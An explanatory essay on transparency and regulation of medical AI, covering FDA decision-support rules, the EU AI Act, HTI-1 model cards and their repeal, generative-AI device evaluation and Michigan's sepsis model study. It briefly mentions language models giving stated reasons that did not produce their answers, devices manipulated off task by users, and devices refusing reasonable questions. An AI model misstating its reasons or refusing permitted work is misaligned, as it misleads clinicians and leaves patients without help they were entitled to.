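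A tool's treatment recommendations may depend on a value judgment that no one has disclosed. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a chemotherapy recommendation that reflects a judgment about how much pain a longer life is worth. The patient can't object to a judgment she doesn't know about. Durán and Jongsma see the lack of choice as the problem, and suggest that the tool rank several suitable treatments and that the patient also be told about their risks. This would help, but the ranking would still depend on what the developer chose to value.

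A doctor also can't tell from average accuracy whether a particular patient is one of the exceptions. An alert that is right for 90% of patients can still be wrong about a woman whose heart rate a nurse mistyped. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) suggests that when people can't understand how a system reached an output, they should at least be able to challenge it. The nurse can point to the error if the screen shows the heart rate that the alert used. If it shows only "62%", she can still object that the patient looks well, but she can't identify what went wrong.

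### Doctors are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Loan officers, judges and doctors can give reasons for their decisions, but they are often mistaken about their motives and make up reasons afterwards. For instance, a well-groomed applicant may be more likely to get a loan than a disheveled one, though few loan officers would give that as the reason. Chander makes the same comparison when he calls the brain the ultimate black box.

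Zerilli and colleagues support some legal right to explanations. They want software to give the kind of reasons people give, such as the few factors that decided a case, rather than a description of its internal workings. Many physicians might be content with that. In interviews reported in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, some were reluctant to trust an AI's ECG reading that they couldn't understand, but they didn't necessarily want to know every parameter. The paper notes that clinicians already rely on laboratory tests and scans they can't fully explain, and suggests that good validation and clear responsibility may matter more.

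Holding software to the same standard as doctors would still require a lot of disclosure. A patient can ask where a surgeon trained and how many times she has done an operation, which is roughly data and process transparency for a person. The double-standard objection is about explaining decisions, so it doesn't justify a vendor hiding its training data or its label.

There are also reasons to hold software to a higher standard than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that this is justified in two kinds of situations. Scale seems a good reason by itself, since one doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, while a fault in the second version of Epic's sepsis model could affect patients at hundreds of hospitals. Software can also be easier to examine. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, with the right requirements in place, outsiders can examine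 an algorithm in ways they can't examine a person. For example, an auditor can change one fact in a patient's record and run the model again, but a doctor can't forget the patient and judge the case afresh.

The objection is strongest when the software is more accurate than the people it would replace, and someone has to demonstrate that it is. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, makes this point about research suggesting that people overrate how well they understand human decision-makers. It also matters whether a clinician reviews the result. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against autonomous black-box tools compelling, but not the case against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

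### Making sense of a performance figure

These arguments don't make any of the four disclosures unnecessary, but they show that the list needs a fifth item, measured performance. A developer could make all four disclosures about a tool that doesn't work. But if a vendor reports only "sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%" for its sepsis alert, a hospital can't interpret those figures. The table shows what else the hospital needs.

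| What the hospital needs to know | Kind of disclosure | What it might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients were in the test, and how many in each group had sepsis | Data | The test included almost nobody over 80 |
| How the testers defined sepsis, and how early an alert had to fire | Process | Alerts counted as correct even after treatment began |
| How many versions the developer tried, and when it chose the threshold | Process | The reported result was partly luck |
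| Which version and threshold the testers used | Algorithmic | The hospital would be running a different model |
| What clinicians saw with each score | Outcome | Clinicians in the test had explanations that the hospital's staff won't get |

The dispute over Epic's first model showed that the definition of sepsis alone can matter a great deal. The last row applies only if the test measured clinicians' decisions as well as the tool's scores. None of the rows requires the model's weights. A hospital that can't get everything should therefore insist first on performance figures and the data and process disclosures needed to interpret them. It should ask next for the full list of inputs, because the list is short and can reveal problems nobody thought to test for.

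Performance figures are especially important for a language-model assistant because the other disclosures are often incomplete or unreliable. The vendor may not know what text the model was trained on, and the model's stated reasons may be false. But if clinicians grade 500 drafted replies and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), or about 60 dangerous errors a month at a hospital that sends 10,000 such replies. The hospital also needs to know what the graders counted as dangerous and which kinds of message they read, since a good result on appointment requests is weak evidence of how well the assistant answers questions about drug doses.

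## What regulators require and can check

A hospital can ask a vendor for performance figures and the information needed to interpret them, but the vendor may refuse. A regulator has more leverage because it can keep the product off the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, and some software counts as a device. In the European Union, certification companies known as notified bodies examine most higher-risk devices under the supervision of national authorities.

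### The device file

To sell an AI device in the United States, a company usually applies to the FDA, arguing that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The application covers the software's purpose, design, risks and test results. Reviewers can put it on hold and ask for more information, such as separate results for women or the qualifications of the doctors who labeled the test scans. Once the product is on sale, inspectors can visit the company and read its records of complaints and design changes. The public normally sees only the FDA's decision and a summary, which the company often writes itself.

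A European manufacturer compiles a similar file, and a notified body examines it before issuing a certificate. The notified body can also make unannounced visits. The public sees even less than in the United States, because EU device law requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, which leaves out most diagnostic software.

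Regulators work largely from documents that companies prepare. FDA reviewers generally study a company's test reports instead of running the software on new patients. If a company submitted only its best results, a reviewer could ask for the test plan and an inspector could search for the other results, but both would need a reason to look.

### The independent-review test

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA review, if it meets four conditions. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies them. The software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently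 review the basis for its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgment.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians four things:

1. The software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for.
2. The inputs it needs, why they matter, how to obtain them and how good they must be.
3. How the developer built and validated the algorithm, in plain language, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies.
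4. Relevant facts about the individual patient, shown with each output, including any missing or unexpected values.

This list touches on all four kinds of transparency and adds measured performance. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients. The FDA applies the same recommendations to proprietary software, so a vendor can't meet the condition by saying the information is secret.

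In one of the agency's examples, a program reads a patient's record and her latest mammogram report, then lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, reports summary performance, and states the program's purpose, users and patients. The program still fails the test because clinicians can't tell which facts it takes from the record or the report, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. They also don't know how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or whether the developer kept the validation data separate.

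The FDA treats software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a device however much its developer discloses, partly because a nurse who has to act at once has no time to review the reasons. Software that reads medical images fails the first condition, however well its vendor explains it. The test of whether staff can review the reasons therefore matters mostly for tools that use patient records to inform less urgent decisions. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for a program that predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but it would regulate one that predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Developers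 therefore can't be sure whether a decision made within a few hours counts.

A tool that passes the test escapes FDA review, and the developer normally decides for itself whether its tool passes. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* acknowledges that this can be a challenge for developers. The arrangement exchanges verification by a regulator for disclosure to a clinician, who can't verify it. The FDA can step in later if it concludes that the product was a device all along. (A separate US rule of 2023, which the government has since moved to repeal, required certain disclosures about predictive tools in health-record software.)

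The FDA's test is hard to apply to language models, because the reasons in their output may not be what produced the answer. The FDA would not regulate a program that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a guideline-based diagnosis. It would regulate the same program if the diagnosis drew on information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources. The developer of a model trained on undisclosed web text might have trouble showing that its diagnoses draw only on such sources.

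### Principles and a draft

For AI that does count as a device, the FDA has published more advice than rules. In June 2024 it issued a set of nonbinding principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, with Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator. The agencies define transparency by how clearly appropriate information reaches the relevant audiences, including patients. This information covers a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. The qualifier, which the agencies don't apply to performance, leaves room for models that nobody can explain. The agencies also advise developers to disclose known biases, failure modes and gaps in the data.

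The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that companies describe in the device file the sources and demographics of the data, how annotators decided on the labels, how the model works, its performance in subgroups, and plans for monitoring it after release. The draft also includes a sample model card that a company could use to inform users and the public.

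The FDA's guidance on AI was still a draft in October 2026. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the FDA received 48 submissions on it and gave the final version only medium priority for fiscal 2026. Some commenters wanted it to cover only advanced types of AI. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that finalizing it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even the final version will consist of recommendations. FDA reviewers can already ask for most of the information it covers when they judge whether a device is safe and effective, but a company may argue that other evidence is enough.

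### The EU's AI Act

The European Union imposes binding duties through its 2024 AI Act, which classifies medical software as high-risk if a notified body already has to examine it as a device. Most diagnostic software meets this condition.

Article 10 requires developers to have suitable data as well as describe it. The training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases and gaps, and consider the setting in which people will use the tool. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias if they follow strict safeguards. The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so someone will have to decide whether a test set with 20 sepsis patients from minority groups is representative enough.

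Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires technical documentation, and an annex lists the contents. Developers must record where the data came from, how they selected, labeled and cleaned it, what main design choices they made and why, and what the system is designed to optimize. The maker of a tool that predicts medical costs would therefore have to write down that it optimized the prediction of costs. The documentation must also include dated and signed test reports. Developers give it to the notified body and the authorities, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it.

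Article 13 covers what the developer must tell organizations that use the system, such as hospitals. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The developer must give performance for specific groups and information about the datasets only when "appropriate", and must describe features that help explain an output only where "applicable". A developer could interpret these conditions in ways that let it disclose less.

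The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers few medical tools. A person can ask for the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision only if the decision significantly affects them and the system is on a separate list of sensitive uses. The list includes software that ranks emergency patients by urgency and software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for health care, but not medical devices in general. If software that reads X-rays misses a patient's tumor, for example, the patient normally would not have this right.

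The Act gives notified bodies unusually strong powers to check developers' claims. It entitles them to full access to the training, validation and test data. If the developer's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own, and as a last resort they can demand the trained model and its parameters. With the full data, a notified body could look for patients who appear in both the training and test sets, which it could not do from a summary.

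These duties do not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices. The Act originally applied them to such products from August 2, 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the date to August 2, 2028. For high-risk systems on the separate list, such as triage software, the agreed date is December 2, 2027. Products already on sale by the relevant date are generally exempt unless the maker significantly changes their design. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly.

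The table sorts the American recommendations and European duties by kind, with a column for measured performance.

| Source and audience | Data | Algorithmic | Process | Outcome | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 principles, for users and patients | Known gaps | Logic, when available | Development | Basis of an output, when available | Performance and limits |
| FDA independent-review test, for clinicians | Whom the data represent | Inputs and general method | Summary of development | Patient-specific facts and missing values | Results of clinical studies |
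| FDA draft of 2025, mainly for the FDA | Sources and demographics | Model description | Labeling, training and tuning | How users see and interpret outputs | Results by subgroup, monitoring plan |
| AI Act, Article 10, a duty on developers | Representative data, search for gaps | None | Collection, labeling and cleaning | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 11, for authorities | Origin and selection | Logic and what it optimizes | Design choices and reasons | Help with interpretation | Signed test reports |
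| AI Act, Article 13, for hospitals | Dataset details, when appropriate | Input requirements | Little | Explanatory features, where applicable | Accuracy, some subgroup results |
| AI Act, Article 86, for affected people | None | None | None | AI's role and main elements of the decision | None |

Authorities get a much fuller account of the reasons behind a developer's choices than hospitals do. This is a weakness because a hospital is often the first to notice that a label doesn't suit its purpose.

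### What the public summaries contain

Researchers have repeatedly checked how much of this information companies publish. The largest audit, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure.

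Scores were 0.88 points higher after 2021, when the FDA and its partners published principles for good machine-learning practice. The improvement is real but small, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that the principles caused it. Some of the devices also date from decades ago, when nobody expected such details.

An older, often repeated figure is that only 4% of cleared imaging products reported patient demographics. It appears to come from Khunte, Chae and colleagues (2023), who examined 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA had cleared by November 2021. Weiner and colleagues repeat the validation figures from the same study. Six products out of 151 is very low, given that most companies must have known at least the ages and sexes of their test patients.

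In Europe, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, scored the public documentation of 14 certified radiology products. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%. Companies rarely described their training data, patients' consent or the limits of the product in particular groups. Fourteen products are too few to represent the whole market, but the company that scored 6.4% could probably have published more, since another published enough to score 60.9%.

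All three studies measured what the public can read. A company may have given the FDA a full table of patients' ages and left it out of the summary. Reviewers may therefore have seen items missing from the summaries, which averaged 3.3 out of 17, but a hospital can't tell which ones. An FDA clearance confirms that the agency accepted the evidence for the stated use, but a hospital with many elderly patients can't find out from most summaries whether the test included any.

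### Trade secrets

Companies often cite trade secrecy to justify short summaries. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. US law forbids FDA staff from revealing trade secrets in device files, and the AI Act places a similar duty on European authorities.

The defense is persuasive for some disclosures. If a company paid radiologists to label half a million scans and then had to publish the scans or the model's weights, a competitor could sell a copy without paying for that work, and fewer companies would invest in the next product. A competitor would get only a few hints from a list of inputs, and almost no help in copying the model from the number of women over 80 in the test set. A rival's sales staff might use a poor result for those women, but buyers need that result to decide whether to buy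 the product.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for weights and training records, and weak for counts, the choice of label and test results.

Confidential review, which Hayes and colleagues suggested, can deal with much of the rest, and device regulators already work in roughly this way. The EU's highest court applied the idea to automated decisions in a February 2025 case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest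 in an explanation.

Confidential review works well for questions that have the same answer for every hospital, such as whether the reported results match the original test records. It works less well when the answer depends on the hospital. A reviewer may know that all the test scans came from two makes of scanner, but a hospital with a third make can't act on that fact without being told. The regulator has to publish the facts buyers need to compare the test conditions with their own, even if it keeps the underlying records confidential.

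### Examining generative AI like a doctor

The FDA's methods depend on a company being able to test a representative sample of what its device will do. This is easier for a sepsis alert, which takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number, than for a chatbot, where a patient can type anything and get almost anything back. On August 18, 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency left open whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in it.

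The FDA's discussion paper first sorts functions by risk on two scales. One runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The other runs from limited to severe consequences if the output is wrong. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department is high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes the agency for not specifying how much evidence each combination of the two scales would require, or which generative tools are devices in the first place.

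The FDA is considering an approach to evaluating devices before sale that is inspired "at a high level" by how human clinicians earn their credentials, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Medical schools test students on a sample of knowledge and skills, rather than on every patient they might meet, and then watch them work. A device's evaluation would likewise have two stages.

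The first stage, benchmarking, runs the device through large sets of test cases. Innolitics lists ten abilities that the FDA might test. They include recognizing an emergency, staying within the intended task when a user tries to manipulate the device, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, giving consistent answers to reworded questions, and performing equally well across dialects and demographic groups. A device could also fail by sending everyone to the emergency department or refusing reasonable questions. The experts who grade the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model, and the FDA would expect the same of a language model used as a grader.

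The second stage is clinical confirmation. Its five methods, roughly in order of rigor, are:

- running the device on past patients' records
- running it silently alongside real care
- testing it with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial

Low-risk devices might not need a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA may let qualified third parties maintain the test data, run some of the tests or grade the answers. This would provide independent verification and make the test questions less likely to end up in a model's training data.

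The approach puts measured performance ahead of algorithmic transparency. The company would have to test the finished product as patients and clinicians will use it, however much or little it knows about the language model inside. The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, including the model's design, the origin of its training data, its failures in health care and how the developer announces updates. Companies that build devices on the model could then refer to the file without reading it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a maker of gel capsules that tells the FDA its ingredients but doesn't tell the drug companies that buy the capsules. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorize the model for any use, so each device maker would still have to prove its own product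 safe and effective. The main weakness is that filing is voluntary, and the FDA itself asks what would make the files useful when model developers have little incentive to disclose.

The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This might include repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review a sample of real conversations. Monitoring would catch some changes that tests before release could not predict, such as an update to the underlying model. But small samples miss rare errors. Suppose an assistant holds 50,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000. About 50 patients a month would get a dangerous answer, and a random review of 300 conversations would have a 74% chance of finding none. Reviewers would need to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance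 of finding at least one.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any device with generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, a consulting firm that helps companies through FDA review, says the agency cleared UpDoc's product, which includes a language model, in December 2025. The spokesperson and Innolitics may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

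### What developers and physicians answered

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of language models, supports the two risk scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that similar products get similar treatment. It also objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it.

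Its main objection to the competence tests is that a device should be shown to work on specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and that "competency" suggests a general ability like a person's. This criticism is fair, because a doctor who passes a difficult exam can usually handle easier versions of the same problems, but a language model that answers exam questions well may change its diagnosis after one misleading hint. Most of the FDA's ten abilities are already fairly specific, though, so the disagreement is smaller in practice than it sounds.

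Individual companies were less worried. The head of UpDoc praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors. The head of Aidoc, which is developing a tool that interprets chest X-rays, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favors shifting evidence collection from before release to after it. Lenz (2026), a regulatory expert, is more skeptical in her commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*. She says the FDA has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do.

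Physicians and hospitals focused on who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight.

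The providers' argument is strong for anything only the developer can see, such as a change to the model's instructions, but weaker for faults that arise where people use the tool. If a hospital's record system sends the assistant an incomplete allergy list, the vendor's benchmarks will not reveal the omission. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, which in her experience is "not always happening", and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

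## What clinicians and hospitals can check

To vet AI tools as Owens recommends, hospitals need enough information about them. Since January 2025, a US rule known as HTI-1 has required vendors to supply much of this information for predictive tools built into health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, issued HTI-1 in 2023. The rule made a kind of model card a condition of ONC certification for record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programs, and 96% had it in 2021, according to ONC's figures in the Federal Register (2025). In October 2026, ONC decided to drop the model card condition.

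### The 31 source attributes

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed voluntary model cards with separate results for different groups of people. A team at Duke University adapted the idea for hospital staff in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which fitted the main facts about Duke's own sepsis model onto one page. The page includes a warning that a nurse can act on without knowing any statistics: staff should not use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because the team had not trained or tested it there.

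HTI-1 turned the idea into a fixed list. ONC's guide to the requirement, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 items, called source attributes, for predictive tools. The table sorts them by the four kinds of transparency, and its last column shows how many items in each row a developer could mark as not available.

| Kind | Source attributes | Number | May be "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
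| Data | Rules for including and excluding training patients; demographics of the training data; relevance of the training data to the intended setting; source of the external test data; demographics of the external test data | 5 | 2 |
| Algorithmic | Whether the model uses any of nine kinds of personal information as inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Process | Approach to making the output fair; approaches to reducing bias; who ran the external test; how they ran it | 4 | 2 |
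| Outcome | None | 0 | 0 |
| No kind: origin | Developer's name and contact details; source of funding | 2 | 0 |
| No kind: output | What the output value is; whether it is a prediction, a recommendation or something else | 2 | 0 |
| No kind: intended use | Purpose; intended patients; intended users; role in the decision; uses to avoid; known risks and limits | 6 | 0 |
| No kind: performance | Validity and fairness in the developer's own test data; validity and fairness in external data; validity and fairness in local data; studies of clinical outcomes | 7 | 5 |
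| No kind: upkeep | How the developer monitors validity; how it monitors fairness; how often it updates the tool; how often it corrects problems | 4 | 2 |

Twenty-one of the 31 attributes fit none of the four kinds. Some of these placements are debatable, since the rules for excluding patients could count as process, and so could the upkeep items if process transparency continued after a tool's release. But the 13 attributes that cover intended use and measured performance don't belong under any of the four. ONC evidently thought hospitals needed a lot of information that the four kinds leave out.

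The attributes provide very little algorithmic transparency. The nine kinds of personal information on the list are race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health assessments. A developer doesn't have to list heart rate, lactate or antibiotic orders as inputs, name the type of model, or give any weights. The list doesn't name insurance, so the developer of the invented alert that gave uninsured patients lower scores might have met the requirement without mentioning insurance.

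The label can also stay vague, because the text does not explicitly require developers to define it. They must describe the value that their tool produces, so the maker of the care program tool would have had to write something like "predicted medical costs", which might have made a hospital committee stop and think. But "probability of sepsis" would probably have been an acceptable description of Epic's first model, even without mentioning the billing codes that defined its label.

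A developer can mark all six items about the tool's external testing and its accuracy in those tests as "not available", which makes them optional in practice. The only validity and fairness results it must report come from test data with the same source as the training data, where a model usually does best. Because the text doesn't specify a measure of validity, a developer could report the area under the curve and leave out the share of alerts that are correct. A committee that finds "not available" beside "external validation" still learns that the vendor has no outside test to show it.

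The list fits language models less well. Vendors may mark 11 items as unavailable, including external testing, but not the demographics of the training data. A vendor that builds on another company's model and doesn't know its training text would have to describe the data it used for fine-tuning, or write something vague about the rest. Such vendors would give more honest answers if they could say "we don't know" for every item.

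### Whether anyone checks the entries

HTI-1 requires developers to keep the descriptions complete, up to date and in plain language, and to analyze and reduce each tool's risks, including risks to validity, fairness, safety and privacy. But the text of these requirements doesn't call for anyone outside the company to repeat a test or compare an entry with the original data, so a certified card is still the developer's own disclosure.

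A committee can catch some problems in a card with arithmetic. Suppose a card gives a sepsis alert's sensitivity as 80%, its specificity as 90% and its positive predictive value as 60%. Each figure looks plausible, and together they determine what share of the test patients had sepsis:

share with sepsis = V(1 − C) / [V(1 − C) + S(1 − V)]

A hospital committee can use the figures on a sepsis alert's model card to calculate what share of the vendor's test patients had sepsis. The formula is V(1 − C) / [V(1 − C) + S(1 − V)], where S is the sensitivity, C the specificity and V the positive predictive value. If the card reports 80%, 90% and 60% respectively, the result is 0.06 / 0.38, or about 16%. If only 5% of the hospital's own patients have sepsis, about 30% of its alerts will be correct, half the figure on the card. Either the vendor tested the alert on unusually sick patients or one of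 the numbers is wrong, and the committee can ask the vendor which.

This method finds inconsistent figures, but it misses false figures that are consistent with each other. To catch those, the hospital has to see the test records or run its own test. Under HTI-1, certified software has to let selected staff record and change the attributes, including validity in local data, so a hospital could add its own result beside the vendor's figure. The same fields were available for other companies' tools, but HTI-1 didn't require anyone to fill them in.

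### Why ONC is removing the list

ONC published its new rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, except for three instructions that take effect on January 1, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) also gives December 28 for the source attributes. The old duty to provide these attributes is therefore still law in early December, though a vendor has little reason to improve a card that it may soon delete.

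The new rule also removes the duty to manage each tool's risks. Vendors will no longer have to regularly review their risk practices and card entries (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

ONC gave most of its reasons when it proposed the change in December 2025. Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one of the cards, or that the cards had led any hospital to drop a poor tool or test a tool on local data. In 2023 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing.

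This evidence is thin. Vendors only began deploying the cards at the start of 2025, so ONC judged them after less than a year. A committee that read a card in the spring and turned down the tool would probably not have published anything about it by December. ONC's source for the claim about clinicians was a letter from the EHR Association, whose members make record software and have to write the cards. After the final rule, the association said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but it did not mention model cards (EHR Association, 2026). The claim may still be true, since a nurse on a night shift could easily skip 31 entries about an alert. But the vendors or hospitals that run the software could have counted how often anyone opened a card, and ONC cited no such count.

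Cost was another reason. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, roughly the present value of saving $108 million every year from 2027 onward. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost. The rule removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements and revises seven others, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). ONC argues in the final text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that vendors will have more time for what hospitals need and that new companies will find it easier to enter the market.

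ONC also objected that HTI-1 was unfair to certified vendors because other companies selling similar AI tools didn't have to comply with it. This is a good criticism of the rule's reach, but it is also a reason to extend the rule, which ONC said it lacked the legal authority to do. Finally, ONC cited a January 2025 presidential order directing agencies to revise or withdraw rules that hindered American AI.

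According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule also treats the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The overlap is smaller than this suggests, because many tools in the record fall outside FDA review, and the nondiscrimination rule puts the duty on hospitals and other providers. They have to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex and age. The source attributes gave them this information, so without the cards, hospitals lose an easy way to meet a duty they still have.

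A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the cards' real readers had always been the hospital staff who buy tools, govern their use and look after safety, rather than bedside clinicians. The wording of HTI-1 supports this objection, since it required vendors to give access to "a limited set of identified users", which a hospital could meet without showing the card to any nurse. Counting how often people open the cards would also underrate this use. If a hospital has 20 predictive tools and five committee members read each card once a year, that is only 100 readings, compared with the many thousands of alerts that nurses see. But the committee members could still use what they read to decide which alerts nurses get.

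ONC had partly anticipated this reply by including administrators in its remark about missing evidence. It had first planned to remove 34 requirements, according to its summary of the proposal. After the comments, it dropped 20 of those removals but kept this one.

The objectors have the better argument about who reads the cards, but neither side has shown that the cards improved anyone's choice of tool. The best argument for a compulsory list may be efficiency. With a federal rule, Epic could write one card for all the hospitals that use its sepsis model. Without the rule, each hospital has to ask for the information, and a small hospital has much less power than a large chain to insist on an answer.

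### What clinicians ask for

Some of what clinicians want to know about their tools appears in the source attributes. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI tool for grading prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know how the tool reached particular outputs, and also wanted general information at the start, such as its known strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to do best. They also asked about its "point of view", such as whether it tended to be strict or lenient in borderline cases.

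HTI-1 covers strengths, weaknesses and purpose reasonably well. It has no item for strictness, but a committee can often work this out from sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% wrongly flags 40% of normal cases, so a pathologist may want to recheck the cases it flags. If the figures are reversed, the tool misses 40% of abnormal cases, and she should recheck the cases it marks as normal.

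Other clinicians have asked for a model's equation and weights, or for charts of the inputs behind each score. The source attributes include neither. Interviews show what clinicians think they would use, which may differ from what they open during a shift. It seems sensible to give clinicians a short warning and the facts about the patient in front of them, and to give the rest to the committee.

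### What Michigan found without the formula

The 2021 test of Epic's first sepsis model shows how much a hospital can learn about a tool without knowing how it works internally. University of Michigan researchers had the scores the software had calculated for their own hospital's patients between December 2018 and October 2019, along with those patients' records. They defined sepsis themselves, combining a public-health surveillance definition with diagnosis codes supported by clinical signs. They counted only scores from before the sepsis began, so recognizing patients who already had it did not improve the model's measured performance.

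Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays. The table shows what an alert at a score of 6 or more would have caught. The study reports the totals, the missed cases and the number of alerts, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

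The model had a sensitivity of 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 83%. The alert would have fired in 18% of all hospital stays, and 12% of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Clinicians had often noticed the sepsis without the alert. Of the 843 patients whose sepsis the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 6,971 patients in all, or about 38 for each one whose treatment the alert might have brought forward. This ratio is probably the most useful number for a committee, and a vendor's card can't provide it because it depends on how well the hospital's staff already recognize and treat sepsis. The same model could be much more useful at a hospital where doctors recognize sepsis late.

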